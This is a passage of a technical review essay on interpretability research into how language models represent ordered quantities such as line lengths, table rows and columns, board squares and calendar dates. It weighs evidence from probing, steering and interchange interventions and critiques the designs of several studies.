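The model must then compute whether the next word fits. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicts newlines with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. The same model therefore uses strongly curved codes for one comparison and nearly straight codes for another.

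### Moving along the curve

The researchers tested the character count with two interventions. In the first, they removed the leading components of the count averages from one early layer. The model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. For comparison, they also removed random subspaces of the same rank.

Second, they changed the count in a prompt whose last line has 42 characters and whose next word is "aluminum". At the last two tokens, in three early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. Making this replacement only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Unlike the column steering, this uses differences of natural size, without a multiplier of 8. It is still a test on one prompt. Replacing one count's average with another's would also work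 as well on a line as on a curve, so the test shows that the model uses the subspace, but not that it needs the curved shape.

Comparing paths between the averages tests whether the geometry is straight or curved. In the half-circle example, the straight path from column 1 to column 5 passes through the centre, which is equally far from all five columns, while the curved path passes through columns 2, 3 and 4. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) makes this comparison with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along the fitted curve moves probability smoothly from one day to the next, while steering in a straight line makes it jump between days that aren't neighbours.

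*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar failure in steering a model's numerical predictions from a normal distribution with a mean of 300 towards one with a mean of 700. On the straight path, the predictions were spread far too widely by the time their mean reached 500, while on the curved path they kept approximately the right spread.

For tables, a researcher could steer a header gradually from column 1 to column 5 and record which cell the model favours at each stage. If the code is straight, the favoured cell should move through columns 2, 3 and 4 in order. The experiments with Qwen3-4B use only one strength per shift, so they don't test this.

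A training experiment gives more mixed evidence on how much the shape matters. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on the line-breaking task by rewarding it for moving its internal character counts towards an ideal helix, without scoring its output. The average error in the position of the line break fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the output reduced it to 4.6, so training towards the helix achieved about 70% of that improvement.

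However, the improvement may not come from the trained subspace. In a parallel experiment on month arithmetic, training the model towards ideal circles raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%. But when Todd and colleagues copied the trained model's activations into the original model only within the trained subspace, accuracy reached just 37.3%. The improvement evidently depended on something else that training had changed.

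Language models represent some ordered quantities along curves and others along straight lines. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) classifies days as a circle and years as a helix, but temperature, age and sentence length as lines. Neither a straight nor a curved column index would be unusual.

### Whether linear interfaces rule out curves

A theoretical argument appears to favour straight lines in every transformer. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the architecture itself forces features into fixed linear subspaces. Their argument has four premises:

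1. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream.
2. Information passes through linear maps, both when a head copies it from one token to another and when the model computes its logits.
3. The model applies the same weights at every token position.
4. The feature has the same value in at least two contexts, and a fixed linear readout recovers it. There is a vector w such that w·h = g(f) in every context, where f is the feature's value and g is some function of it.

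Two activations with the same feature value therefore have the same projection onto w and can differ only in directions perpendicular to it. Saurez and colleagues conclude that all information about the feature lies in one subspace, the same in every context. They add that a feature with K linearly separable values needs at most K − 1 dimensions.

Much of this conclusion is already in the fourth premise, which assumes a linear readout. The argument adds that the readout must be the same in all contexts. If a head copies a table's column index through fixed weights, one readout direction should therefore work in Markdown, comma-separated text and HTML. The format experiments with Qwen3-4B fitted a new probe for each format, so they don't show whether one direction would work for all three.

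The argument allows curves inside the subspace. Columns on the parabola (c, c²) satisfy every premise with w = (1, 0), because the first entry gives the column. Columns on a circle also satisfy them, since g can be any function, including a cosine. The limit on dimensions doesn't exclude any arrangement, because twenty points can never span more than 19 dimensions. A feature has to lie along a single direction only if it has two values.

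The proof also doesn't determine the subspace. It splits each activation into a relevant part, which has the required projection onto w, and a remainder perpendicular to w. The proof assumes this split is unique, but with w = (1, 0), the activation (3, 5) can be split into (3, 0) and (0, 5) or into (3, 2) and (0, 3). Requiring the relevant part to be parallel to w would make the split unique, but the subspace would then be a line by definition, even for a feature whose values lie on a circle.

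Saurez and colleagues trained small transformers on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96, and replaced the usual linear output layer with an MLP. One model was about 95% accurate on held-out problems, but a linear probe on its activations reached only about 20%, and the numbers did not form a circle. In other runs the numbers did form a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. The experiment suggests that a nonlinear output allows other arrangements, but the one the linear probe could read was a curve in a low-rank subspace.

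Saurez and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that they leave open when a subspace shrinks to a single direction, and that features acting through queries and keys may not follow the theorem. A head that matches a header's column with a cell's column uses the column index through queries and keys.

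## Whether row and column occupy separate directions

A table cell has two coordinates, and a straight or curved line describes only one. If row and column have separate directions, a researcher can change one coordinate without changing the other. The model could instead have a separate vector for every cell, and a probe could still predict both indices perfectly.

### Additive and conjunctive codes

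In an additive code, the average activation at row r and column c is a sum,

h_rc = m + a_r + b_c,

where m is the same for all cells, a_r depends only on the row and b_c only on the column. In a conjunctive code, h_rc = m + v_rc, where every cell has its own vector v_rc, and two cells in the same row need not have anything in common. The next table gives an example of each for a grid with two rows and two columns.

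| Cell | Additive code | Conjunctive code |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Row 1, column 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Row 2, column 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Row 2, column 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The interaction term tells the two codes apart:

h_11 − h_12 − h_21 + h_22.

In an additive code the term is zero, so the step from column 1 to column 2 is the same in both rows. In the conjunctive example the term is (1, −1, −1, 1).

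Both codes allow perfect linear decoding. In the conjunctive example, the sum of the third and fourth entries is 0 in row 1 and 1 in row 2, and the sum of the second and fourth entries does the same for the columns. To tell the codes apart, a researcher has to fit the probe on three cells and test it on the fourth, whose row and column each appear in training but never together. In an additive code, h_22 equals h_12 + h_21 − h_11, so a linear probe that correctly decodes the first three cells also correctly decodes the fourth. In the conjunctive example, the fourth entry is zero in all three training cells, so a ridge probe gives it no weight and predicts the average training label, which is row 1.33 instead of row 2.

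A real model may combine the codes. If the activation is (r, c, rc), the third entry contains an interaction, but the first entry still holds the row alone and the second the column alone. The useful quantity is therefore the interaction's share of the variance between cells. When every cell has its own entry, as in the earlier example, this share is 1/3 for a 2 by 2 grid and 6/11 for a 3 by 4 grid.

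A zero interaction also doesn't guarantee separate directions. A model could number the cells in reading order along one direction u, so that the cell in row r and column c of a four-column table has the activation (4r + c)u. This code is additive, but moving down one row has the same effect as moving four columns to the right. In a table with three rows and four columns, a linear readout of the cell number has an R² of 0.90 for the row and 0.10 for the column.

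### Content plus one index

Research on how language models keep the facts in a text apart began with the idea of a single index for each fact. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) used passages in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the model has to link him to Thailand rather than France. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model marks an entity and its attribute with a shared tag, called a binding ID, and later retrieves the attribute whose tag matches that of the entity in the question.

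They also propose that the tag is a vector that adds to the content. For attribute a in pair k, the activation is

f(a) + b(k),

and entities follow the same formula with vectors of their own. This is an additive code in which the two factors are content and pair number instead of row and column. If it is correct, the difference b(1) − b(0) is the same for every country.

Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They then added it to the activations of the first country and subtracted it from those of the second, which should swap the tags. They did the same for the names. The next table gives the accuracy on questions about each of the two people, counting the original pairing as correct.

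| Tags exchanged | With the estimated difference | With a random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 and 1.00 | |
| Countries only | 0.00 and 0.03 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Names only | 0.00 and 0.01 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 and 0.99 | 0.97 and 1.00 |

The last row is the most informative because exchanging both sets of tags restores the original answers. If the intervention merely damaged the activations, applying it to both sets would do more damage than applying it to one. One average difference works across countries, so the interaction between content and pair number must be small, at least in the directions the model uses for this task.

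How well the model tells two tags apart depends on the distance between their vectors. Feng and Steinhardt erased the existing tags in a 13-billion-parameter model and added various weighted sums of binding vectors. Accuracy was close to 50% when the two pairs received nearly the same vector, and consistently high when the vectors were far apart. Tags also carried over between tasks. On capitals-task passages with three pairs, where chance is 0.33, vectors estimated from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88, vectors from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and vectors from a task with biographies, whose attributes are several tokens long, gave only 0.47. Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which the model uses a different mechanism, so binding IDs are common but not universal.

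Unlike a set of tags, a coordinate needs an order. Dai and colleagues looked for one in their study of objects in boxes, using prompts that put the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M, the map in Box H and so on, for seven boxes. They applied PCA to the activations at the box's letter in the question. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, such as layer 8, the boxes line up along the first principal component by their ordering index, which is the order in which the prompt introduces them.

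They then moved the activation of the first box along that component in steps of fixed size. One step made the model answer "stone" instead of "coffee", and two steps made it answer "map". In the three examples that the paper prints in full, 15 of 18 interventions produced the intended object, and the other three produced the object in a neighbouring box. Averaged over 1,000 prompts, each object's logit peaked at roughly the number of steps needed to reach its box. As printed, the formula for this intervention also quadruples the activation's existing component in the subspace before adding any steps. A second version, which added only the average difference between two boxes, gave similar results.

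In this task, the ordering index is the same as the pair number. A text that gives several facts about each of several people could have one running index of facts, or two indices, one for the person and one for the kind of fact.

### Stories that hide a table

The same three researchers took up that case in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026). They generated small tables with three entities and four relations, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each as a short story. One table lists three men and, for each, the city where he was born, the city where he lives, a city he loves and a city he dislikes. Its story begins with Brad, who was born in Paris and lives in Houston, and later turns to Gary, who was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. "Berlin" has entity index 2 because Gary is the second person in the story, and relation index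 2 because the city where someone lives is the second kind of fact the story introduces.

Dai and colleagues ran Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 stories in each of five domains: cities, countries, jobs, objects, and family or work relationships. They collected the activations of the twelve attribute tokens in each story at layer 15, and used PLS to predict each token's entity index and relation index. Two to five components gave a nearly perfect fit in every domain and in both models. The signal is strongest between layers 10 and 20. When the researchers plotted the activations on the first two components, the twelve kinds of attribute formed a rough grid, with the entity index increasing in one direction and the relation index in another. They call this arrangement a cell-based binding representation (CBR).

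A running count of facts can't explain this fit, because it would give an average R² of 0.5 over the two indices, by the same arithmetic as for a table with three rows and four columns. But a conjunctive code can explain both the fit and the plot. Suppose the activation has twelve entries, and each attribute has a 1 in the entry for its own cell. Weighting the entries by their entity index recovers that index exactly, and weighting them by their relation index recovers that one. PLS would find both sets of weights with two components. Because it picks directions that line up with the labels, the plot would be a perfect grid even though all twelve vectors are equally far apart.

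Dai and colleagues came closer to a test with unseen cells when they checked that their result doesn't depend on one repetitive pattern. They wrote stories in 13 patterns, each of which leaves some cells of the grid empty, and fitted PLS on one pattern and tested it on another. Pattern 8 has eight filled cells, and two of them, entity 2 with relation 4 and entity 3 with relation 1, are empty in pattern 5. An additive code fitted on pattern 5 should predict these two cells as accurately as the other six, while the twelve-entry code would predict the average label for both.

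Dai and colleagues report that predictions transfer well between patterns, which favours an additive code. The exceptions mostly involve the three simplest patterns, in which the relation index alone identifies each attribute. However, they score each pattern as a whole, so the twelve-entry code would still reach an average R² of about 0.69 from pattern 5 to pattern 8, because six of the eight cells were filled during fitting. Separate scores for the cells that were empty during fitting would give a much clearer answer, and the researchers already have the data to calculate them.

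### Relation index or relation meaning

A relation's index in the stories is easy to confuse with its meaning, just as a column's index is with its header. In the printed examples of each domain, the relations always come in the same order, so relation 1 in the city stories is always the birthplace. Within one domain, a representation of the relation's meaning would therefore predict its index perfectly.

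In another set of stories, Dai and colleagues shuffled the facts about the second and third person but kept the order in which the first person's facts introduced the relations. A projection fitted on the shuffled stories predicted the indices in the original stories with an R² of about 0.8, and one fitted on the original stories also worked on the shuffled ones. So the relation index can't only count facts within each person's part of the story. It could still reflect the relation's meaning, because moving a fact about a birthplace doesn't change which relation it expresses.

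Dai and colleagues conclude that the subspace contains semantic information as well as indices, and one of their experiments supports this. They wrote stories about jobs in which some of the four relations had similar meanings. In one version a person works in two jobs and hates two others, and in the other versions the split is one and three or three and one. If the subspace held only an index, the similarity between attributes would be the same in all versions. Instead, attributes with similar relations formed blocks, and the boundary between the blocks moved with the split. A random projection showed this pattern much less clearly. The researchers could measure how much of the relation coordinate is an index by introducing the relations in a random order in each story.

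Transfer between domains is a partial test, because relation 2 is a home in one domain and a place of design in another. A projection fitted on one domain predicted the indices in others with mixed success. Dai and colleagues therefore reject a single subspace for all contexts and suggest that the subspaces differ by a shift. To test this, they added a translation vector to each activation before applying the projection, and the scores improved.

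This improvement follows from how the vector is calculated. For each pair of indices, the translation is the average activation in the first domain minus the average in the second. Choosing which translation to add therefore requires knowing the indices that the projection is meant to predict. Suppose index k has the activation (k, 0) in the first domain and (0, k) in the second, so that the two codes share no direction. The translation for index k is (k, −k), and adding it to (0, k) gives (k, 0), so the projection from the first domain works perfectly.

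Dai and colleagues discuss whether the translation contains index information, and report that for some pairs of domains the translation alone predicts the indices better than the untranslated activation does. Using one translation for all twelve cells would fix this, and a single translation would be enough if the domains share their entity and relation directions and differ only by a constant.

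### Changing one index and leaving the other

For their interventions, Dai and colleagues used a question that gives one example of a relation without naming it: "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" In the story, Sean lives in Perm and Jose lives in Berlin, so the answer is "Berlin". Dai and colleagues propose that the model takes the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose", combines them at the last token, and retrieves the attribute whose indices match.

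Their most striking result is a map that they call a logit landscape. They sampled 10,000 points in the plane of the first two PLS components. For each attribute in 50 stories, they shifted its activation in the story according to

h* = h + αWᵀ(p − Wh),

where Wh is the attribute's place in the plane and p is the sampled point, and they recorded the logit of that attribute when it was the correct answer. The map divides into cells. Each cell belongs to one pair of indices, and the attribute with those indices has the highest logit there.

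The map would look like this even if the cells had no such meaning for the model. The formula leaves an activation unchanged when p is the attribute's own place, and changes it more as p moves away. If any change in this plane makes the correct answer less likely, each attribute's logit will peak at its own place and the plane will divide into regions around the twelve clusters. The peaks would be in the same places even with the paper's α of −0.4, which, taken literally, pushes each activation away from the sampled point instead of towards it. A researcher could test whether the cells work as addresses by moving "Perm" into the cell for Jose's home, asking about Jose, and checking whether the model answers "Perm".

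The landscape does show that the model is sensitive to these directions. In a simpler experiment that supports this, Dai and colleagues amplified each attribute's component in the subspace, and accuracy fell significantly as the amplification increased. Adding the same component along random directions had little or no effect, though this comparison is fair only if both changes are equally large.

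Steering provides better evidence that the indices work separately. The researchers averaged the difference between attributes with neighbouring relation indices and added it to the example attribute in the question. In one illustration, this moves "Australia" from relation 1 to relation 2, and the expected answer changes from "China" to "France", which belongs to the same entity but the next relation. They also shifted the entity index at the query entity and either index at the last token. In all five domains and both models, the logit of the original answer fell and that of the expected answer rose.

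Dai and colleagues compare only the original and the expected answer, although a story has twelve attributes. If shifting the relation also shifted the entity, an answer in another row should gain more than the expected answer. The logits of all twelve would show how much shifting one index also changes the other. They also chose the strength of the shift by searching between 0.4 and 1.6, so the experiment doesn't establish that a shift of natural size is enough.

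The researchers chose the question with an example because it rules out other strategies. If the question were "Jose is now living in?", the model could match similar words in the story and copy what follows them, without using any indices. Their results show what the models can do when the relation has no name. A typical question about a table names the header, and language models appear to mix several retrieval mechanisms then.

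Dai and colleagues also gave the models the original tables instead of the stories. The plots again resemble a grid, and steering with the same kind of question has similar effects in both models. In these tables, the entity index is the row index and the relation index is the column index, so this is the most direct evidence that the two-index account applies to tables. However, the names and values are single-token words, so the apparent column index could instead be the number of tokens since the start of the line.

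### A whole board in one vector

Representing position is harder for models of board games than for models reading a table in a prompt, because a single activation has to hold the contents of every square. A table's contents can be spread over many tokens, and each token needs only its own row and column.

An additive code for location can't distinguish every board. Suppose a black piece in row i and column j contributes a_i + b_j, and the activation is the sum over all black pieces. Pieces at (1, 1) and (2, 2) then give a_1 + a_2 + b_1 + b_2, and so do pieces at (1, 2) and (2, 1). The difference between the two activations is the interaction term, which is zero in an additive code. To store the board, the model therefore needs some information that depends on row and column jointly, but it doesn't have to give every square an unrelated vector.

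Tensor product representations can encode which item is in which position. They combine a vector f for each item with a vector r for its position by multiplying every entry of f with every entry of r, written f ⊗ r, and then add up the results. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use the sequence 2, 1, 7 as an example. If a model only added up vectors for the three digits, it could not distinguish this sequence from 2, 7, 1. The tensor product representation is instead f_2 ⊗ r_1st + f_1 ⊗ r_2nd + f_7 ⊗ r_3rd, where f depends only on the digit and r only on its position.

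Zhang and McCoy fitted such representations to the activations of three language models, including Qwen3-8B, at the full stop after short subject-verb-object sentences, with R² above 0.60. They report that the approximation also generalizes to combinations of content and position that they held out of training, which are equivalent to unseen cells in a grid. They tested only sequences and sentences, not grids.

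Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, applied the idea to a small transformer that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the board from its activations. For each of the 64 squares, a probe predicts whether the square is empty, holds a piece of the player whose turn it is, or holds an opponent's piece. Lee and colleagues call these three states colours. Their new probe splits each square into a row and a column:

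T = M(h), score(i, j, c) = ⟨T, u_i ⊗ v_j ⊗ f_c⟩.

The linear map M turns the activation h into a three-dimensional array T. The vectors u_i, v_j and f_c represent row i, column j and colour c. To score colour c for the square at row i and column j, the probe multiplies each entry of T by the matching entry of the outer product of these three vectors and adds up the results. It then picks the colour with the highest score. Lee and colleagues also trained a version with one vector for each square instead of separate row and column vectors. All the probes in the next table predict the board with about 99% accuracy.

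| Probe | Dimensions | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate linear probes | 64 squares with 3 colours each | 98,304 |
| Row, column and colour | 8, 8 and 2 | 65,670 |
| Square and colour | 52 and 2 | 56,582 |

The middle probe needs a third fewer parameters than the linear probes, but the saving comes from how it represents colours, so it isn't evidence that rows and columns are separate factors. Only differences between scores matter, so two dimensions are enough for three colours. Linear probes without the redundant third dimension would need 65,536 parameters, slightly fewer than the middle probe. The middle probe's eight dimensions for eight rows and eight for eight columns also leave room for 64 independent squares. Lee and colleagues explain that this probe merely rewrites the linear ones, and they found that its row vectors are close to perpendicular, as if each row had an entry of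 its own.

A test of shared rows and columns would need fewer than eight dimensions for each. For example, with six, 64 squares would have to share 36 places. This would work only if the model's directions for the squares had a suitable structure. The version with 52 dimensions does compress the squares. A standard low-rank approximation of the linear probes with about as many parameters reaches only 85% accuracy, so the linear directions have additional structure, but this probe doesn't divide it into rows and columns.

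The square vectors in that compressed probe reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors are also its neighbours on the board. Row distance and column distance together explain 54% of the variance in how similar the vectors are. When Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with sums of random vectors for the same boards, the figure was 24%, so the probe's design and the statistics of the game account for part of the effect. The analysis uses a separate average for each combination of row distance and column distance, so it doesn't show that the two contributions add.

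Lee and colleagues also used the probes to change the colour of squares in the model's activations, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Errors fell almost to zero, but for every test board they tried all strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 in steps of 0.25, and all combinations of strengths when they changed several squares. The results show that a suitable strength exists for nearly every board, but not that one fixed strength works for all boards. Ordinary linear probes did equally well, so the interventions provide no evidence for the factored form. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model computes tensor products or keeps separate subspaces for squares and colours.

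### Sudoku without cells

In Sudoku, the natural unit is larger than a cell. The player fills a 9 by 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on written-out solutions, and it completely solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Each token specifies a row, a column and a digit, so the model doesn't have to infer where a digit is.

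Probes on the activations at the token that marks the end of the starting digits identified the digit in each cell with a peak accuracy of 0.8. Probes for whether a given row, column or box already contains a given digit were perfectly accurate in the middle layers, as were probes for whether a digit could still go in a given empty cell, which depends only on whether the digit is missing from the cell's row, column and box.

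The directions of these last probes closely fit an additive code. If the direction for "5 is possible in this cell" is the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for the row, column and box, then the directions for two cells that share only a row should have a cosine of 1/3. The cosine should be 2/3 for cells that share a row and a box, and zero for unrelated cells. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of about 0.33 and 0.65 for the first two cases, and found that the directions for unrelated cells were nearly perpendicular.

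The same structure explains why individual cells are hard to decode. Placing 5s at row 1, column 1 and row 2, column 4 fills the same rows, columns and boxes as placing them at row 1, column 4 and row 2, column 1. A code that records only which rows, columns and boxes contain a 5 can't distinguish the two arrangements. The model's task is to determine where a digit may still go, and the code is enough for that because both arrangements rule out the same cells.

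To test whether the model uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 puzzles and copied three components from the state after the next digit into the state before it. The components indicate that the digit is already in the cell's row, column and box. At layer 4, the logit for placing that digit fell by about 25, from an average of 16.8, and the model's preferred move changed in 99% of cases. Because the researchers changed all three together, the result doesn't show what changing the row component alone would do.

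The Sudoku model has separate directions for rows and columns, but they aren't coordinates like a table's row index. Row 3 has its own direction for each digit, and these results don't show that row 3 is represented between rows 2 and 4. Positions in space, however, are ordered. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan et al., 2025) studies object positions described in text, and Dai and colleagues cite it as an example of spatial information in linear form. Linear probes could read horizontal and vertical position from either an additive or a conjunctive code. Fitting the probes without one combination, such as objects that are both high up and on the left, and then testing them on it would show which code a model has.

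## The difference between information that can be read and information that is used

A column index can be easy to decode, evenly spaced and cleanly separate from the row index without the model using it to answer questions. Causal use requires both necessity and sufficiency. Necessity means that removing the coordinate harms the behaviour that depends on it. Without a column index, the model should fail to find Bo's age but still perform tasks that don't involve columns. Sufficiency means that setting the coordinate to another value changes the answer to the contents of the matching cell. Changing the column from 3 to 2 should change the answer from "63" to "Lima", not to "41" or a word from outside the table.

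Necessity and sufficiency can each hold without the other. Suppose a model keeps two copies of the column index and reads the second only when the first is missing. Setting the first copy to 2 moves the answer to column 2, but removing it does no harm, so it is sufficient but not necessary. A direction that marks the end of a question could be necessary but not sufficient, because removing it could make every lookup fail, yet no value along it would select a column. Sufficiency is the more specific evidence, because many interventions make a model fail but very few make it give a particular answer, such as "Lima".

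### Interchange interventions

Steering requires a guess about how long the added vector should be. An interchange intervention avoids the guess by taking the new value from another run of the model. It replaces only the part of an activation that lies in a subspace with the same part from another prompt. Researchers call the prompt under study the base and the other prompt the source. For the column index in the running table, the steps are:

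1. Take as the base the running table with the question "What is the age of Bo? Answer:".
2. Take as the source the same prompt with columns 2 and 3 exchanged, headers included. The correct answer to both is "63", but "age" is in column 3 of the base and column 2 of the source.
3. Run the model on the source and save the residual stream at the word "age" in the question, at one layer.
4. Run the model on the base and, at the same layer and word, replace h_base with h′ = h_base − UUᵀh_base + UUᵀh_source.
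5. Let the remaining layers finish and read the answer.

If the base activation is (3, 1), the source activation is (2, 5) and the subspace is the first entry, the result is (2, 1).

As with patching the whole vector between these two tables, the model should answer "Lima" if the subspace holds the column index and "63" if it holds the header's meaning. Neither prompt produces "Lima" without patching, so copying the source's answer can't explain an answer of "Lima".

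The prediction comes from a small causal model of the task. Its row variable is the position of the requested name, its column variable is the position of the requested header, and its answer is the entry at that row and column. Setting the column to the source's value of 2 while leaving the row at 2 gives "Lima".

### Training the subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the subspace by making this prediction the training target. The researcher chooses a layer, a token and a rank, and starts from a random U with perpendicular columns of length one. For each pair of base and source, the causal model supplies the answer y* that should follow the interchange. Training then minimizes

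L(U) = −average over pairs of log p(y* | base, with the part in U taken from the source).

Gradient descent changes U while the language model stays frozen, and a standard matrix factorization keeps the columns of U perpendicular. In the example, each step raises the probability of "Lima". The training pairs must have varied names, headers and values, or U could fit something specific to one table. The researcher then applies U to new pairs and counts how often the model outputs y*.

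This objective, unlike a probe's, depends on what later layers do with the activation. In the three-entry toy model, it would rule out the regression direction because later layers don't read it. Training on the outcome can also give misleading results, so a successful search needs its own controls.

### Dates that a probe can read

The clearest example of the difference between information that can be read and information that is used comes from *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026), a preprint on calendar arithmetic. The preprint tests language models on questions such as how many days lie between March 15th and June 22nd. Most of its analysis concerns Gemma 2 2B, which answers 42% of such questions correctly.

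Their ridge probe predicts the sine and cosine of the day of the year, so that December 31 lies next to January 1. Its R² is 0.996 at layer 20 and 0.981 at layer 1, the second of 26 layers. They ran their ablations at layer 1 and also trained a rank-4 subspace there with a method they call DAS. The next table shows how removing various subspaces changed accuracy.

| Removed subspace | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
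|---|---|
| Probe direction | 0.6 |
| Four random directions, on average | 0.04 |
| Four directions from LEACE, a method for erasing linear information about a label | −1.0 |
| Four directions from PCA or from differences between class means | 18.5 |
| Trained subspace of rank 4 | 42.0 |

Removing the trained subspace left no correct answers. Accuracy also fell sharply in three other models, from 44% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, from 51% to 0% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 51% to 6% in Gemma 2 9B. Removing random subspaces lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points in any of the three.

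A probe can decode the date with a high R² even when the model has learned nothing about calendars. In Pythia 1.4B, the R² is 0.956 before the model is trained and 0.998 at the end of training. The prompt contains the month and the day as words, and random weights preserve enough information about them for a regression to work out the day of the year.

The average principal angle between the probe and trained subspaces is about 88 degrees, which is also what random subspaces give. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the probe is no closer to the model's computation than noise. Part of their explanation is a first-order approximation. For an output f and a direction u of length one,

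f(h) − f(h − (u·h)u) ≈ (u·h)(u·∇f).

Removing u therefore changes the output by roughly the activation's component along u times the output's sensitivity to movement along u. A probe's weights depend on how activations covary with the label, but not on the gradient ∇f, so the directions that best decode the label need not be the ones that affect the output.

This explains why the two directions can differ, but not why they should be perpendicular. The angle also predicts the effect of an ablation poorly. The subspace from PCA lies 86.7 degrees from the trained one, barely closer than the probe, yet removing it caused a drop of 18.5 points. The paper's bound on the damage from a given angle assumes equal variance in all directions, but its measurements show that the variance is concentrated in about a dozen directions.

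The harmless removal of the probe direction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the direction of a probe's weights can leave the stored value in place, as in the toy model. The loss of 18.5 points from removing directions of high variance or between class means suggests that removing the probe direction had left something the model needs. The LEACE result is evidence against this, since LEACE targets all linear information about the date and did no harm. Another limitation is that the researchers fitted the probe on prompts labelled with one date each, while the duration questions contain two. It is safe to conclude only that Gemma 2 2B doesn't depend on this particular probe direction at layer 1. It could still depend on a linear representation of the date in other directions or at other tokens.

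### Whether the trained subspace holds the date

Standard DAS tests whether substituting another value makes the model produce the answer for that value. Fadnavis and colleagues instead trained their subspace under ablation, without a source prompt, so their objective tests only whether the subspace is necessary.

The preprint describes this objective inconsistently. In its main text and pseudocode, training minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer with the subspace removed. That would find directions the model can do without, the opposite of the reported result. In the list of symbols, training maximizes this loss, and the appendix gives final values such as −105.3. A negative log-likelihood can't be below zero, so these values probably have their sign reversed, and the researchers probably did maximize the loss.

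A search for the directions whose removal does the most damage can find those that carry a date, but it can also find others that the model depends on for different reasons. The size of the damage favours the second explanation. Removing the four directions raised the loss by 68.8 nats, which divides the probability of the correct answer by about 10³⁰. A model that had lost just the dates and guessed evenly among 365 durations would have a loss of only 5.9 nats. In one of the paper's comparisons, none of the ablated model's answers began with a whole number, although a model that had lost just the dates should still give numbers, but wrong ones.

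The intervention also removes about 19% of the activation's length, compared with 4% for a random subspace and 3% for the probe, so the random controls don't match it in size. Removing the four directions one at a time raised the loss by only 0.08 to 0.51 nats, compared with 68.8 for removing them together. Fadnavis and colleagues interpret this contrast as cooperation between the directions, but a model that breaks down once the disturbance passes a threshold would behave the same way.

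The location of the ablation raises a further doubt. The appendix places it at the "pre-token position", apparently the last token before the answer. If so, the dates would still be intact at their own tokens, and attention heads in later layers could read them there. The researchers locate the main routing of date information in layers 11 and 12, so removing a date from the last token at layer 1 should do limited harm, and the collapse would need another cause.

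The damage is limited mostly to duration questions. With the same directions removed, the model still answered all the simple sums and number sequences correctly. On questions about how many items remain after some are taken away, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. The subspace is therefore specific to something in the duration questions, possibly their wording. Removing it roughly halved accuracy on duration questions with a different template, from 17.5% to 8.5%.

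Features extracted from the activations also suggest that wording plays a role. The layer 1 features most closely aligned with the subspace respond to forms of "to be", such as the "is" at the end of the prompt. The subspace holds 5.0% of the activation's squared length at "January", 13.0% at the space after the month and 11.3% at the final "is".

Some evidence connects the subspace with dates. Of the model's input vectors for tokens, those closest to the subspace belong to January, February, March and the corresponding numerals. Subspaces trained on two halves of the questions also differ by less than 15 degrees on average, but training could find the same weak point in the model twice. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, subspaces of higher rank don't contain the one of rank 4, and removing 8 or 12 trained directions lowers the score by 33 or 35 points, less than the 44 points from removing four. If one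 set of four directions held the dates, a successful search for twelve should include it, and removing all twelve should do at least as much damage.

An interchange would give a much clearer result. The researchers could copy the four coordinates from a prompt that begins with April 15th into the prompt that begins with March 15th. If the subspace holds the date, the model's answer should change from 99 days to 68. They could also replace the coordinates with their average over many prompts, which removes the dates but keeps whatever all the prompts share.

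Fadnavis and colleagues report neither test. They tried to repair an ablated Qwen model with date coordinates from Gemma, but recovered only 2.9% of the lost accuracy, which was not significantly better than with shuffled dates. The two models may use different coordinates, so this failure is weak evidence about either one. The preprint establishes that answering duration questions depends on these directions, but not that the directions hold the dates.

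### A decoded ordering index with no effect

In *Gradient descent finds parametric manifolds*, an essay marked as work in progress, Ransome found a similar split in Qwen3-14B and did test sufficiency. Each prompt introduces two to six people in a restaurant, who each fill a container with a drink, and then asks what one of them believes is in their container. Ransome studied each person's ordering index and used random padding to break its link with token position.

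Linear probes on the name tokens recovered the index with 98% accuracy. Ransome took the top three principal components of the probe weights, and the activations formed a curve in that subspace, ordered by index. If the model used this curve to connect people with drinks, swapping the activations' components in that subspace between two names should make it answer with the other person's drink. The swap had no effect at any layer tested.

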